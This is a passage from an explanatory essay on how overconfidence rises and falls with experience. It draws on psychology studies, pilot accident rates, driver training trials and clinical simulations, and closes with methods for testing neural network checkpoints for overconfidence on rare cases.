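Sanchez and Dunning looked for the same pattern in financial knowledge in their other two studies. People's ratings of their knowledge rose steeply with age among young adults, levelled off until late adulthood, and then rose again, while actual knowledge grew slowly and steadily throughout. People of different ages also belong to different generations, so learning may not explain all of this. Self-ratings also aren't probabilities, so the size of any overconfidence gap is unknown.

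A study of truck drivers by Hoffman and Burks, which Park describes, matches the peak claim more closely. Drivers estimated how many miles they drove each week. With experience, their average estimate rose and then fell, while their actual mileage kept rising, so overestimation must have shrunk in the later period. However, the drivers were estimating ordinary weeks, not rare cases.

Four large surveys of scientific knowledge, spanning 30 years, found a similar peak in overconfidence among people with intermediate knowledge, according to Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*. The surveys compared people who know different amounts, and someone in the intermediate group may never have been in the lowest group or be progressing toward the highest.

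### Introductory courses and invented terms

*Learning More Than You Can Know* (Atir and Dunning, 2025) reports the experiments that come closest to testing, in people, the claim that overconfidence rises. The researchers asked people about technical terms, some of which did not exist. Nobody can know what a non-existent term means, so any increase in confidence about it is an increase in overconfidence. The same reasoning applies to the language model that grew confident about people absent from its training data.

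After an introductory finance class, students claimed more familiarity with invented finance terms than students in a comparison class did. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about these terms, even when they had a financial incentive to be accurate. A class on psychology and law had the same effect, which was still detectable two years later.

In a talk published in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026), Dunning said that 83% of the psychology and law students claimed some knowledge of the invented concepts. Some people claim to know invented terms without taking any class, so the effect of the class is smaller than that figure suggests. Dunning gave no figure for the comparison class, saying only that the proportion there was much lower.

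Students choose their classes, so those who took finance may have differed from the others in ways that affected how their confidence changed. To avoid this problem, Atir and Dunning ran two further experiments in which they randomly assigned people to introductory training on GPS or on another topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real GPS material that the training had not covered, even after the researchers adjusted for their test performance.

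The comparison group also received training, so a general boost from having just learned something can't explain the result. This makes the GPS experiments the best evidence for the rise claim in people. But the participants had only an introduction to the subject, so the experiments don't show what happens once learners have mastered the common material.

Atir and Dunning found support for two explanations. One is that people who have taken a course see themselves as more expert, and so expect to know the terms in that field. The other is that a basic understanding of a subject lets people think of a plausible meaning for a term they have never seen. For example, someone who has learned that GPS receivers time signals from satellites could easily imagine a meaning for the made-up term "orbital echo correction". A warning about how little the course covered might make people less likely to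 expect to know every term, but the made-up term would still sound plausible.

More advanced knowledge may have the opposite effect. In the same talk, Dunning described experiments in which people judged whether scientific headlines were true. Most people accepted too many, but those who knew more science judged more accurately, mainly because they were better at rejecting false headlines. If a first course makes people accept nonsense and years of study help them reject it, overconfidence could rise and then fall, as the peak claim predicts. Testing that would require following the same people through both stages.

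The John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* describes research by Han and Dunning in which experts were at least as confident in their wrong answers as non-experts were in theirs. This result does not by itself show that the experts were overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated expert can be more confident in wrong answers than a novice is. Suppose a novice gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time. An expert gives half of their answers 60% confidence and the other half 90%, and is right at those rates. Neither is overconfident, but the expert's wrong answers have an average confidence of 66%, compared with the novice's 50%.

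### Easy examples first

The order in which people see examples can also affect their confidence. Cate, Jordan and Sanson (2026) told people that many kanji, the characters used in Japanese writing, look like what they mean, then asked them to guess the meanings of a series of kanji. Some participants started with characters that closely resemble their meanings and worked towards ones that look nothing like what they mean, while others saw the opposite order.

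In two experiments, learners who started with the easy kanji thought they had done better. They were also more confident about future tasks that require reading kanji, such as following a recipe. Cate and colleagues had expected this because beginners may judge their ability by how easily their first attempts went.

The result is relevant because common cases are often the easy ones and learners usually meet them first. However, both groups had seen the whole series, including the hard characters, before giving their ratings. If early success still affects confidence after people have struggled with hard cases, the effect may be larger in learners who have not met any. The experiment varied difficulty, not frequency, so it supports the rise claim only by analogy.

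Omnicuris, a medical education site, recommends mixing easy and difficult tasks early in a course to give students a more realistic view of their ability. This is reasonable, but Cate and colleagues compared two fixed orders, so their experiments don't show how a mixture would perform. Starting with hard cases might also discourage some learners or slow them down.

Confidence can rise without any practice. Scimex's *It might not take much for people to get overly confident* describes an experiment in which some people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane. The video did not teach them how to land one, but they became more confident that they could do it in an emergency. Part of the confidence that comes with training may likewise be due to familiarity alone, so an experiment testing whether training raises confidence should give its comparison group equally familiar material that teaches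 nothing useful.

### Regression to the mean

Critics argue that some findings of overconfidence could be statistical artifacts. They mainly dispute the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least competent people appear to overestimate themselves most. In a typical example from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences talk, about 1,100 medical trainees estimated their grades after an obstetrics exam. Those who got Ds and Fs thought they had earned a B or B minus, while the best slightly underestimated themselves.

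To see the objection, suppose test scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $s$. People's estimates of their scores are $d$ points too high on average, and rise by $b$ points for each extra point actually scored. The lowest quarter of a bell curve averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, and the top quarter is equally far above it. The average overestimates are then

$$\text{lowest quarter: } d+1.27(1-b)s,\qquad \text{top quarter: } d-1.27(1-b)s.$$

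If the standard deviation of scores ($s$) is 10 points, learners overestimate their scores by 5 points on average ($d$), and their estimates rise by 0.3 points for each extra point they score ($b$), then the lowest-scoring quarter overestimate their scores by 14 points and the top quarter underestimate theirs by 4. A general tendency to overestimate and a weak link between estimates and scores are enough to produce this usual Dunning-Kruger pattern.

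The link can be weak because people do not know how good they are, which would be a real failure of self-knowledge. It can also be weak because test scores partly depend on luck. Suppose everyone knows their own skill exactly and estimates their score accordingly, but luck accounts for 30% of the variation in scores. Then $d$ is zero and $b$ is 0.7, and the lowest-scoring quarter still seem to overestimate themselves by about 4 points, because many of them were unlucky on the day. This is regression to the mean, and it resembles the earlier problem of judging a forecaster only on days when a disaster happened.

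Researchers can avoid mistaking bad luck for overconfidence by using two tests. They can sort people by their scores on the first and compare their estimates with their scores on the second, where low scorers on the first are no more likely than anyone else to be unlucky. Dunning replies to critics that statisticians have established ways to correct for the problem and that other researchers have used them to examine the effect. This answers the charge that everyone has overlooked the problem, but it doesn't show how much of the effect remains after the correction. Park adds that people still misjudged themselves in repeats of the original experiment that paid them for accuracy, so the errors aren't just due to carelessness.

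Regression to the mean can't explain the surge in confidence among beginners. When people are sorted by score, it makes some look more overconfident and others less so, but it doesn't change the average over everyone. Sanchez and Dunning's curves average all participants at each trial, and they show overconfidence. Regression to the mean also can't explain the GPS experiments, because chance would affect both randomly assigned groups in the same way.

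The Dunning-Kruger effect also seems to conflict with the finding that beginners start out modest. *The psychology of being a beginner* (2022) resolves this by separating complete beginners, who recognise that they know nothing, from people with a little experience, whose confidence surges. People with the lowest scores on a test of everyday knowledge or professional skill are rarely complete beginners, so many could already have learned enough for their confidence to surge.

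### The hard-easy effect

A second objection concerns the difficulty of the task. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It can arise if people know only roughly how well they are doing and fall back on what they usually expect. For instance, suppose someone expects to get 70% right on most tasks and gives this expectation as much weight as their actual accuracy:

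$$\text{confidence}=0.5\times 70\%+0.5\times\text{accuracy}.$$

If people are 60% confident on a task where they get 50% right and 80% confident on one where they get 90% right, they are overconfident by 10 points on the first and underconfident by 10 points on the second. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* attributes such effects of difficulty to statistical noise and people's imperfect knowledge of their own and others' performance.

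Rare cases are usually harder than common ones, which is a serious problem for the gap claim. A fair comparison needs common cases of similar difficulty.

The hard-easy effect explains less of the beginners' surge. The diagnosis task was hard, so some overconfidence was to be expected, but the task's difficulty hardly changed. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points while confidence rose by 23. In the formula above, a 5-point increase in accuracy raises confidence by only 2.5 points.

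Difficulty also affects different kinds of overconfidence differently. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish overestimation (thinking you did better than you did), overplacement (thinking you did better than other people) and overprecision (being too sure that your beliefs are right). On easy tasks, people can underestimate their own scores but underestimate everyone else's even more, so they wrongly believe they are above average. A study that asks people to rank themselves against others can therefore find overconfidence even when they underestimate their own scores.

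Measured overconfidence also depends on the choice of questions. Dunning asked Americans in which season the Earth is closest to the Sun. They were about 80% sure of their answers, but only 15% correctly chose winter. Most chose summer, presumably because things usually get warmer as they approach a source of heat. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* notes that on very difficult questions where the most common answer is wrong, more confident answers can even be less likely to be right.

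A quiz of such questions would make almost anyone look overconfident, so it is weak evidence about people's calibration in general. But these questions closely resemble rare cases that look familiar, where a rule that usually works gives the wrong answer. The answers show that people can be very confident in such cases. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to draw questions at random from those that people face.

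Feedback does not always eliminate overconfidence, even in people with long experience. *Unskilled and optimistic* studied competitive bridge players who predicted their results before each session and learned afterwards how accurate they had been. They knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias, yet they kept predicting better results than they got. The weaker players knew they were weaker, so lack of self-knowledge cannot fully explain the Dunning-Kruger effect.

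The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* cites a 2025 study by Heck and colleagues that found similar overconfidence in tournament chess players, whose public ratings change after each game. According to Dunning, the players thought their ratings understated their ability by up to 180 points on average. A player who was 180 points stronger than their rating would score about 74% against equally rated opponents, instead of 50%. These findings count against the idea that overconfidence always fades with practice, but they concern players' overall results, not rare positions.

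### Risks learned from experience

People can learn about a risk by reading a description, such as a leaflet that says a drug harms one patient in 50. They can also learn from experience, by taking the risk repeatedly and seeing what happens. Someone who relies on experience may never encounter the rare outcome. If an event has a 1-in-50 chance of occurring on each try, the chance that it has not occurred after 20 tries is

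$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67.$$

About 67% of people will therefore have seen nothing go wrong. The share is still 36% after 50 tries and falls below 5% only after about 150.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), tested how this affects choices. They gave 100 students in Israel problems in which they chose between two options. Half of the students read a description of the payoffs and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to draw sample outcomes before making one choice that counted for real money. Four of the six problems offered a gamble or a certain amount:

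| Gamble | Certain alternative | Rare outcome | Took the gamble after a description | Took the gamble after experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |

In every row, students who learned from experience chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. The gamble in the third row is the most like a rare hazard, and twice as many students took it after learning from experience as after reading about it.

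The students had drawn few samples, with a median of 15 per problem across both buttons. Averaged over the problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also relied more on what they had seen recently. The second half of their draws correctly predicted 75% of their choices, and the first half only 59%. Rare events are less likely to have happened recently, so this could make people neglect them even after many draws.

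Later work has mostly confirmed that small samples are the main cause of the difference between description and experience. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found that the largest cause was people stopping sampling too early to see every possible outcome. A difference remained when the samples were almost perfectly representative, so there must be other causes.

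Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four possible causes of the gap in one experiment: unrepresentative samples, dislike of unknown probabilities, the way people received the information, and memory. In direct comparisons of choices, only samples with too few rare events had a significant effect by themselves. A further analysis using a model of people's preferences suggested that people who saw representative samples gave rare events too much weight, as people who read descriptions do.

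People may neglect rare events largely because they have not seen them, not because they reason badly about what they have seen. If so, the problem is easier to fix, since a clear statistic can replace hundreds of tries. Hertwig and colleagues mention a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen one of these seizures, but can look up the rate.

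However, small samples do not necessarily make people overconfident on average. Suppose 1,000 people each try something with a 1-in-50 risk 20 times, and each estimates the risk as the share of tries that went wrong. About 670 of them see no bad outcomes and estimate the risk at zero. The rest estimate it at 6% on average. The average over all 1,000 is 2%, the true risk, because the minority's large overestimates offset the majority's small underestimates. The group is therefore not overconfident on average, even though most of its members would accept the risk as if it did not exist.

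### Expecting the danger and taking the risk

People's choices can also suggest overconfidence when their stated beliefs do not. *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (Szollosi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) investigated a puzzling result from an earlier experiment by Barron and Yechiam. Participants in that experiment repeatedly chose between losing 3 points for certain and a gamble with a 15% chance of losing 20. Both options lost 3 points on average. Most people preferred the gamble, as if they thought the large loss was unlikely. But when asked, they put its probability at about 25%. At that probability, the gamble would have lost 5 points on average, so they should have avoided it.

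Szollosi and colleagues found the same pattern in three experiments with 40, 132 and 240 participants. Most participants made 120 choices and, from the 41st onwards, also estimated the chance that the large loss would come next. The others only watched the outcomes and gave estimates. Participants saw the results of both options every time, so they saw the losses even when they chose the safe option.

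The explanation seems to be that most participants thought they could predict when the loss would come, although the sequence was random. After a large loss, they tended to think another was unlikely for a while, and then increasingly expected one. Someone who thinks this way can believe that losses are common and still gamble on most turns, because they expect to avoid the loss on those turns. Noise may also have inflated the estimates, since errors in judging a low probability tend to pull answers towards the middle of the scale. When participants earned money only for accurate estimates and did not have to choose, their estimates were closer to 15%.

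The people who put the risk at 25% were underconfident by the usual definition, because they gave the harmless outcome a probability of 75% when it occurred 85% of the time. They wrongly believed they could tell which turns were dangerous, and asking them only about the overall risk would not have revealed this mistake. Accident records reveal even less because, like the Waymo recall, they show what a driver did but not what the driver believed.

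## Pilots, drivers and clinicians in their early years of practice

Accident records are still the main evidence about private pilots, the group for whom the peak claim is best known. *The Killing Zone* (Craig, 2026), a safety book by a flight instructor first published in 2001, argues that pilots are in most danger between about 50 and 350 flight hours. In Knecht's summary of the hypothesis, mastering the aircraft has made these pilots overconfident, but they have little experience of rare, difficult events.

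### Craig's accident counts

Craig's original evidence came from US accident reports for 1983 to 2000. According to *Risk Management For New Pilots*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), about three-quarters of the student and private pilots in fatal accidents had under 500 flight hours, and well over half had between 50 and 350.

The third edition adds newer data and includes non-fatal accidents. Craig said on episode 123 of Sporty's *Pilot's Discretion Podcast* that there were 12,406 accidents from 2012 to 2023, with the pilot unhurt in 72% of them. In the ten years to 2021, private pilots with up to 1,000 hours had 3,588 accidents, 514 of them fatal. Student pilots flying alone had 661, of which 41 were fatal. Craig divides the average number of pilots in each group by the group's accidents over the decade, and gets one accident for every 46 private pilots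 and one for every 243 students. He credits the students' lower rate to flight instructors, who must approve a student's solo flying.

The comparison is rough. The student figure includes only accidents on solo flights but is divided by all students, who do much of their flying with an instructor. The private-pilot figure excludes accidents to pilots with more than 1,000 hours but is divided by all private pilots. Neither figure adjusts for hours flown.

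Still, the loss of supervision is a serious alternative to overconfidence as an explanation. People typically pass the private pilot's test at about 65 hours, near the start of the supposed danger zone, and Craig himself attributes much of the rise in accidents after 50 hours to new pilots flying without an instructor's oversight. An instructor can cancel a student's flight because of bad weather. Once no instructor can do that, accidents could rise even if the pilot's confidence stays the same.

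### Accident counts and accident rates

Accident counts also depend on how many pilots there are at each experience level. Suppose 10,000 pilots have 100 to 200 flight hours and 100 of them crash in a year, while 1,000 pilots have 1,000 to 1,100 hours and 20 of them crash. The first group has five times as many crashes, but each pilot in it is half as likely to crash.

Few people become private pilots with under 50 flight hours, and from 250 hours private pilots can leave the group by qualifying as commercial pilots. A graph of private pilots' accidents by flight hours would therefore rise and then fall even if they all faced the same risk. Craig acknowledges in the new edition that there are fewer private pilots at higher hours.

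Knecht, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration, measured how closely accident counts track the number of pilots at each level of experience. He grouped pilots with an instrument rating, which qualifies them to fly in cloud, into 100-hour bands of flight time and compared how many in each band had accidents with how many did not. The correlation was 0.845, so the number of pilots at each level accounts for about 71% of the variation in accident counts (0.845 squared).

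That leaves room for real differences in risk, so in the same 2015 analysis Knecht calculated rates. His data covered 67,687 pilots licensed after 1995. Of these, 1,868 had a serious or fatal accident between January 2003 and August 2007, and 65,819 did not. In each band he divided the accident pilots by all the pilots, and then by 4.65 to get a yearly rate. Bands with few pilots gave erratic results, sometimes a very high rate next to a rate of zero, so he gave them less weight when fitting a smooth curve:

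$$r(x)=b+A\,\frac{(\ln x-\delta)^{\alpha-1}\,e^{-(\ln x-\delta)/\beta}}{\beta^{\alpha}\,\Gamma(\alpha)}.$$

Here $x$ is total flight hours, $b$ is a constant risk that every pilot faces, and $A$ scales the height of the hump. The values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ set its position and width, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a standard extension of factorials. The curve peaks at $x=e^{\delta+(\alpha-1)\beta}$. With Knecht's fitted values, that is about 500 hours for pilots without an instrument rating and 830 for those with one. The same values give these rates:

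| Total flight hours | Accidents per 100 pilots a year, no instrument rating | Accidents per 100 pilots a year, instrument rating |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 350 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| 5,000 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Both curves are still rising at 350 hours, where Craig's zone ends. At 2,000 hours, the rate for pilots without an instrument rating is about 60% above the constant risk, and the rate for those with one is about five times the constant risk. Knecht concludes that a danger zone seems to exist but may be much wider than Craig thought, extending well beyond 2,000 hours. *New Zealand fixed wing aviation accidents* also reports a wide zone, with accidents more likely among pilots with 200 to 2,000 hours.

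Knecht calls his conclusions tentative. He considers the predictions fairly reliable only up to about 250 hours for pilots without an instrument rating and 500 for those with one. Both peaks lie beyond those limits, so the data are weakest where risk stops rising and starts to fall.

The rates also count accidents per pilot, whereas the usual measure, according to the AOPA Air Safety Institute's *26th Nall Report*, is accidents per 100,000 hours flown. Knecht's estimates imply that pilots with an instrument rating flew about 275 hours a year and the others about 67. Those with the rating had slightly more accidents per pilot, but only about a quarter as many per hour flown. If pilots with 500 total hours also fly more each year than pilots with 100, the rate per pilot will rise between those two points even if every hour is equally safe. Knecht points out that reading risk from the curve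 falsely assumes that all pilots fly the same number of hours a year.

Knecht (2012), in *Predicting General Aviation Accident Frequency From Pilot Total Flight Hours*, gives further reasons why total hours are a poor guide to risk. Pilots who make short trips do more take-offs and landings per hour, and some pilots' totals include professional flying, which is safer.

Neither Craig nor Knecht measured confidence. Accident rates, however well measured, depend on the conditions pilots meet as well as on their judgment, and a new pilot who starts making longer trips will meet weather that local training flights rarely involve. The hypothesis is also about rare events, while Knecht's rates combine all kinds of accidents. According to AOPA, minor accidents, such as those on landing, usually come from a lack of skill, while accidents in bad weather are often fatal and have more to do with decisions.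 A hump that appeared only in the weather accidents would be better evidence for Craig's explanation.

### Crash risk after the driving test

New drivers' crash risk falls from the start. Among about 23,000 Norwegian drivers aged 18 to 20, the risk halved during the first nine or ten months of driving. *The effectiveness of advanced driver training* (Beanland and Huemmer, 2021), a review of 82 publications, describes a study of 151,880 teenagers in Nebraska. Of those who had learned through supervised practice, 12.9% crashed in their first year with a provisional licence and 9.5% in their second. For those who had taken a driving course, the figures were 11.1% and 8.4%.

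Crashes are uncommon while learners drive with a supervisor. In an Ontario survey that Beanland and Huemmer cite, only 3% of young drivers reported a collision at the learner stage. Risk jumps when learners start driving alone, then falls as they gain experience. Craig's figures for students and private pilots show a similar jump. If drivers do become more overconfident some months into solo driving, this must raise their crash risk by less than their growing skill lowers it.

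### Skid courses

Skids are rare for most drivers, and several countries have required novices to practise handling them. *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?*, a page from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports that compulsory skid courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland either had no effect on crash risk or increased it. According to SWOV, the courses are too short to make the right reactions automatic, but drivers leave thinking they have mastered them and so take more risks. International Fleet World's *IRF paper outlines adverse effects of skid training* reports that novices in Norway had more crashes after the course.

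The largest study that also measured confidence found no such harm. Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990. For *Does increased confidence among novice drivers imply a decrease in safety?* (2004), Katila and colleagues sent questionnaires to 41,000 new drivers, half licensed just before the change and half just after, and about three-quarters replied. The two groups had similar numbers of accidents on slippery roads. In a separate survey of 1,300 drivers, those who had taken the course were more confident of their skills on slippery roads and less afraid of driving on them.

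Higher confidence therefore did not lead to more crashes. The course may have improved drivers' skills enough to justify their confidence, or the drivers may have been overconfident without taking more risks. Katila and colleagues did not test the drivers' skills, so they could not tell which explanation was correct. The Finnish course raised drivers' confidence even though, as Beanland and Huemmer note, it was meant to teach them to recognise risks and avoid slippery roads altogether.

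Skid training also gives learners a little practice at the rare event itself, whereas the rise claim concerns practice on common cases. Studies of this training can show whether brief exposure to a hazard makes people too sure they can handle it, but not whether months of uneventful driving would do the same.

### Teaching skills and teaching limits

Gregersen (1996), in *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill*, compared two ways of teaching the same emergency manoeuvre in Sweden. One group practised braking and avoiding an obstacle on a slippery surface until they were as good at it as possible. The other group's training aimed to show them that their skill in such situations might be limited and unpredictable. Beanland and Huemmer report that 53 learners were assigned to the groups at random. A week later the groups were equally skilled, but those who had trained for skill rated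 themselves higher and were more likely to overestimate what they could do.

The groups had the same skill, so the difference in their ratings was a difference in overconfidence. This makes the experiment the best controlled evidence on drivers. But it had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether skill training raised confidence, insight training lowered it, or both.

In a New Zealand trial, researchers randomly assigned 36 teenage drivers to a week of car-handling training, a week of training in spotting hazards and judging their own ability, or no training. Car-handling training improved the teenagers' driving skills but not their ability to spot hazards. The other course improved their ability to spot hazards and reduced their confidence. The teenagers then swapped courses, so the researchers couldn't measure how long the effects lasted.

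Whether insight training prevents crashes is less clear. *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2017) argues that it can and that courses in emergency skills can increase crashes. The review's evidence is more mixed. After Denmark introduced lessons that emphasised hazards and defensive driving, new drivers had fewer crashes for the distance they drove, but only in their first 18 months. The new lessons were also better structured, so the emphasis on hazards may not have caused the drop.

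A Swedish programme combined exercises against overconfidence with professional lessons in which learners described the risks they saw as they drove. In their first year of driving alone, its 846 learners reported 0.44 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 0.30 for 947 learners taught only by parents or other private supervisors. In the second year, the programme's learners reported fewer crashes than the others, at 0.17 compared with 0.24. Gregersen, who ran the study, suggested that the extra tasks had overloaded learners who were still mastering the controls. That explanation is untested, but the first-year result is hard to reconcile with the view that lowering novices' confidence makes them safer straight away.

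Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) tried adapting a skid course to different types of driver, such as thrill-seekers and cautious drivers. They found no significant effect on accidents or confidence among 169 students in Norway. *Optimism Bias*, a review of attempts to make drivers less optimistic about their own skill and safety, calls the evidence limited and conflicting, but considers methods based on insight the most promising. It also notes that drivers rate themselves lower when they expect someone to check their estimates. Some of the overconfidence measured by questionnaires may therefore come from careless or boastful answers.

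Training can also increase crashes without affecting confidence. In DeKalb County, Georgia, researchers randomly assigned over 16,000 high school students to a 70-hour driving course, a 21-hour course or neither. A first analysis found that both courses improved students' driving skills, and that trained students had fewer crashes in their first six months with a licence. A reanalysis that accounted for driving exposure and when students got their licences found that those who took the long course had more crashes than untrained students. Both courses led more students to get a licence, and to do so sooner, so Beanland and Huemmer suggest that earlier driving cancelled out any benefit from better skills. A higher crash rate after a course is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence unless the study also measured confidence.

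### Clinicians and rare procedures

Doctors practise many procedures on models before performing them on patients, and their teachers often judge the training by how confident they feel afterwards. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education Interventions* (Hashimoto, Hasdianda and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which primary care doctors learned to give joint injections through simulation, rated their confidence, and later gave injections in real clinics. The more confident doctors tended to do worse (correlation −0.253, p = 0.02).

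The correlation is weak and accounts for about 6% of the variation in performance. The p-value implies roughly 85 observations, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.04 and −0.44. The result is evidence that confidence after training was a poor guide to who would do well. It does not show that the doctors were overconfident on average, because the correlation would be the same if they had all rated themselves 20 points lower. Hashimoto and colleagues present it as an example of beginners overestimating themselves, which the correlation alone cannot establish.

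Binstadt, Dahms and colleagues (2019), in *When the Learner Is the Expert*, studied procedures that really are rare. The participants were experienced emergency physicians at a US teaching hospital, who attended a two-hour training session each year with four procedures in each. Before and after, they marked their confidence on a line 100 millimetres long. It rose for all 30 procedures taught over eight years, including these:

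| Procedure | Year | Median times done or practised before | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean on a woman whose heart has stopped | 2013 | 0 | 31 | 72 |
| Same | 2017 | 4 | 34 | 74 |
| Cutting the corner of the eyelids to relieve pressure on the eye | 2012 | 0 | 30 | 66 |
| Same | 2017 | 3 | 65 | 83 |
| Opening the chest to restart the heart | 2012 | 3 | 44 | 66 |
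| Same | 2019 | 6 | 67 | 84 |

The starting figures count against the simplest version of the idea that mastering common cases makes people confident on rare ones. These physicians had mastered everyday emergency work but were not at all confident about procedures that most of them had never done. Their confidence in a procedure mostly rose with their experience of that procedure.

About half an hour of practice then raised confidence in the caesarean by roughly 40 points. Binstadt and colleagues did not measure how well the physicians performed, so nobody knows whether their skill rose as much. Four years later, confidence in the caesarean was almost back where it had started, while confidence in the eyelid procedure had held up. A lapse in practice makes a physician overconfident only if skill fades faster than confidence.

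Overconfidence may shrink as early-career doctors gain experience, which would fit the later part of the peak claim. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Residents need competence not confidence*, asked 44 trainee neurologists in South Korea and their supervisors to rate the trainees' ability at 13 kinds of clinical task. Trainees in their first two years tended to rate themselves higher than their supervisors did, and those in their third and fourth years tended to rate themselves lower. However, the study compared different trainees at one point in time, and the junior trainees had followed a new curriculum that the seniors had only partly experienced. The tasks were also general, such as communicating with patients and working with colleagues, not rare emergencies.

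None of these studies of pilots, drivers and clinicians measured both confidence and competence on rare events in the same people over time. Gregersen measured both, but only once, a week after training. One difficulty is that such a study needs many participants. At Nebraska's crash rate, the 36 teenagers in the New Zealand trial would have about five crashes in total in their first year, few of them involving a rare hazard. Most of the studies large enough to count crashes relied on questionnaires and official records, which do not test skill. The DeKalb trial was large and did measure skill, but Beanland and Huemmer mention no measure of confidence in it. Gregersen's experiment and the New Zealand trial measured both skill and confidence, but were too small to show whether overconfidence causes crashes.

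## How to test a learner at the intermediate stage

A neural network is easier to follow through training than a pilot or a doctor, because a developer can save checkpoints and give every checkpoint the same test. To test the gap claim and the peak claim, an evaluator needs groups of rare cases chosen in advance, common cases of similar difficulty, and enough rare cases to tell a real gap from chance. Testing the rise claim requires a separate experiment.

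### Choosing the rare cases

The best way to measure rarity is to count how often each kind of case appeared in the learner's training. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) compared how well language models trained on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia recalled a fact with how many times they had seen it. Even exact counts are imperfect, because a model can sometimes guess a fact from related ones.

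When the training data are secret, an evaluator needs a stand-in for how often the learner saw each case, such as a film's popularity for facts about films. For driving, *TaCarla* (2026) describes each scene in words and gives a high score to descriptions that fit few other scenes. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) ranks kinds of driving by frequency and treats those outside the most frequent 80% as rare. Night driving counts as rare because 88% of scenes are in daylight. But night driving isn't rare for a system trained mostly at night, so the stand-in should resemble the learner's own training data.

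Some rarity scores also measure danger. *nuReasoning* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score driving clips from 1 to 10, with the top scores for extremely rare events that involve an imminent collision or a highly unusual hazard. Such scores help find hazards, but a larger overconfidence gap on high-scoring clips could be due to the clips' difficulty rather than their rarity. The scores also depend on how the vehicle behaved, so sorting clips by score risks sorting them by outcome.

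Waymo relied more on fixed rules. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) sorted Waymo's driving logs into 11 groups, such as construction zones, cyclists and debris on the road. The automated search picked out 6,888 of 6.4 million miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. That leaves 0.03% of all driving, ten times the figure given in *MTR-VP*. The resulting 4,021 segments contain almost no ordinary driving, so an evaluator would have to add some for comparison. About half of the segments are for training, and a system trained on them has had more practice with such scenes than it would get at their natural frequency.

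### Matching for difficulty

Without matching for difficulty, a test can make rarity look more important than it is. Suppose a test gives these results:

| Group | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All common cases | 92% | 94% | 2 |
| Hard common cases | 42% | 68% | 26 |
| Rare cases | 40% | 70% | 30 |

The gap on rare cases is 28 points larger than on common cases overall, but only 4 points larger than on common cases of similar difficulty. Most of the difference is therefore associated with difficulty rather than rarity.

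To identify hard common cases, the evaluator can use experts' ratings of difficulty or the accuracy of another model that has had plenty of practice on both common and rare cases. The evaluator should not pick the ones the learner got wrong, since that selects cases by the outcome being measured. It also helps to compare questions of the same kind, such as those about the directors of obscure films with those about the directors of famous films. With invented facts, researchers can choose at random which ones to make rare, so that the groups differ only by chance apart from frequency.

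### Scoring each checkpoint

At each checkpoint, the evaluator records accuracy, confidence and how often the learner declines to answer, separately for each group. The same measure of confidence has to work at every stage. Wang and colleagues used answer probabilities because their pretraining checkpoints were poor at stating confidence in words. An evaluator who switched to stated percentages after post-training could mistake the change of measure for a change in confidence.

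Checkpoints also need to be close together, because widely spaced ones could miss a brief peak. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the quality of a confidence score could fall considerably from one pass through the fine-tuning data to the next.

*I-CALM* measures a model's willingness to decline in two steps. The model first either answers or says "I don't know". If it declines, the evaluator asks for its best guess. Together, the initial answers and the guesses give the model's accuracy on all the rare cases. The guesses also show which answers the model was right to withhold.

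Small changes in the instructions can greatly change how many questions a model answers. On questions that emphasise obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% when *I-CALM* gave it no special instructions and 29% when told to say "I don't know" if uncertain. With that instruction, it withheld 88% of its wrong answers but kept only 47% of its right ones. The same instruction led Llama-3-8B to answer just 0.2% of the questions. The instructions therefore have to be worded the same way at every checkpoint. Models follow instructions unreliably before post-training, so a fixed confidence threshold may be a better test at that stage than an invitation to decline.

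The procedure is more complicated with people because they learn from being tested. A trainee who faces a rare emergency in one test has already practised it by the next. Each session therefore needs new cases of similar difficulty, and the trainee should not learn the answers until the study ends.

### Locating the intermediate stage

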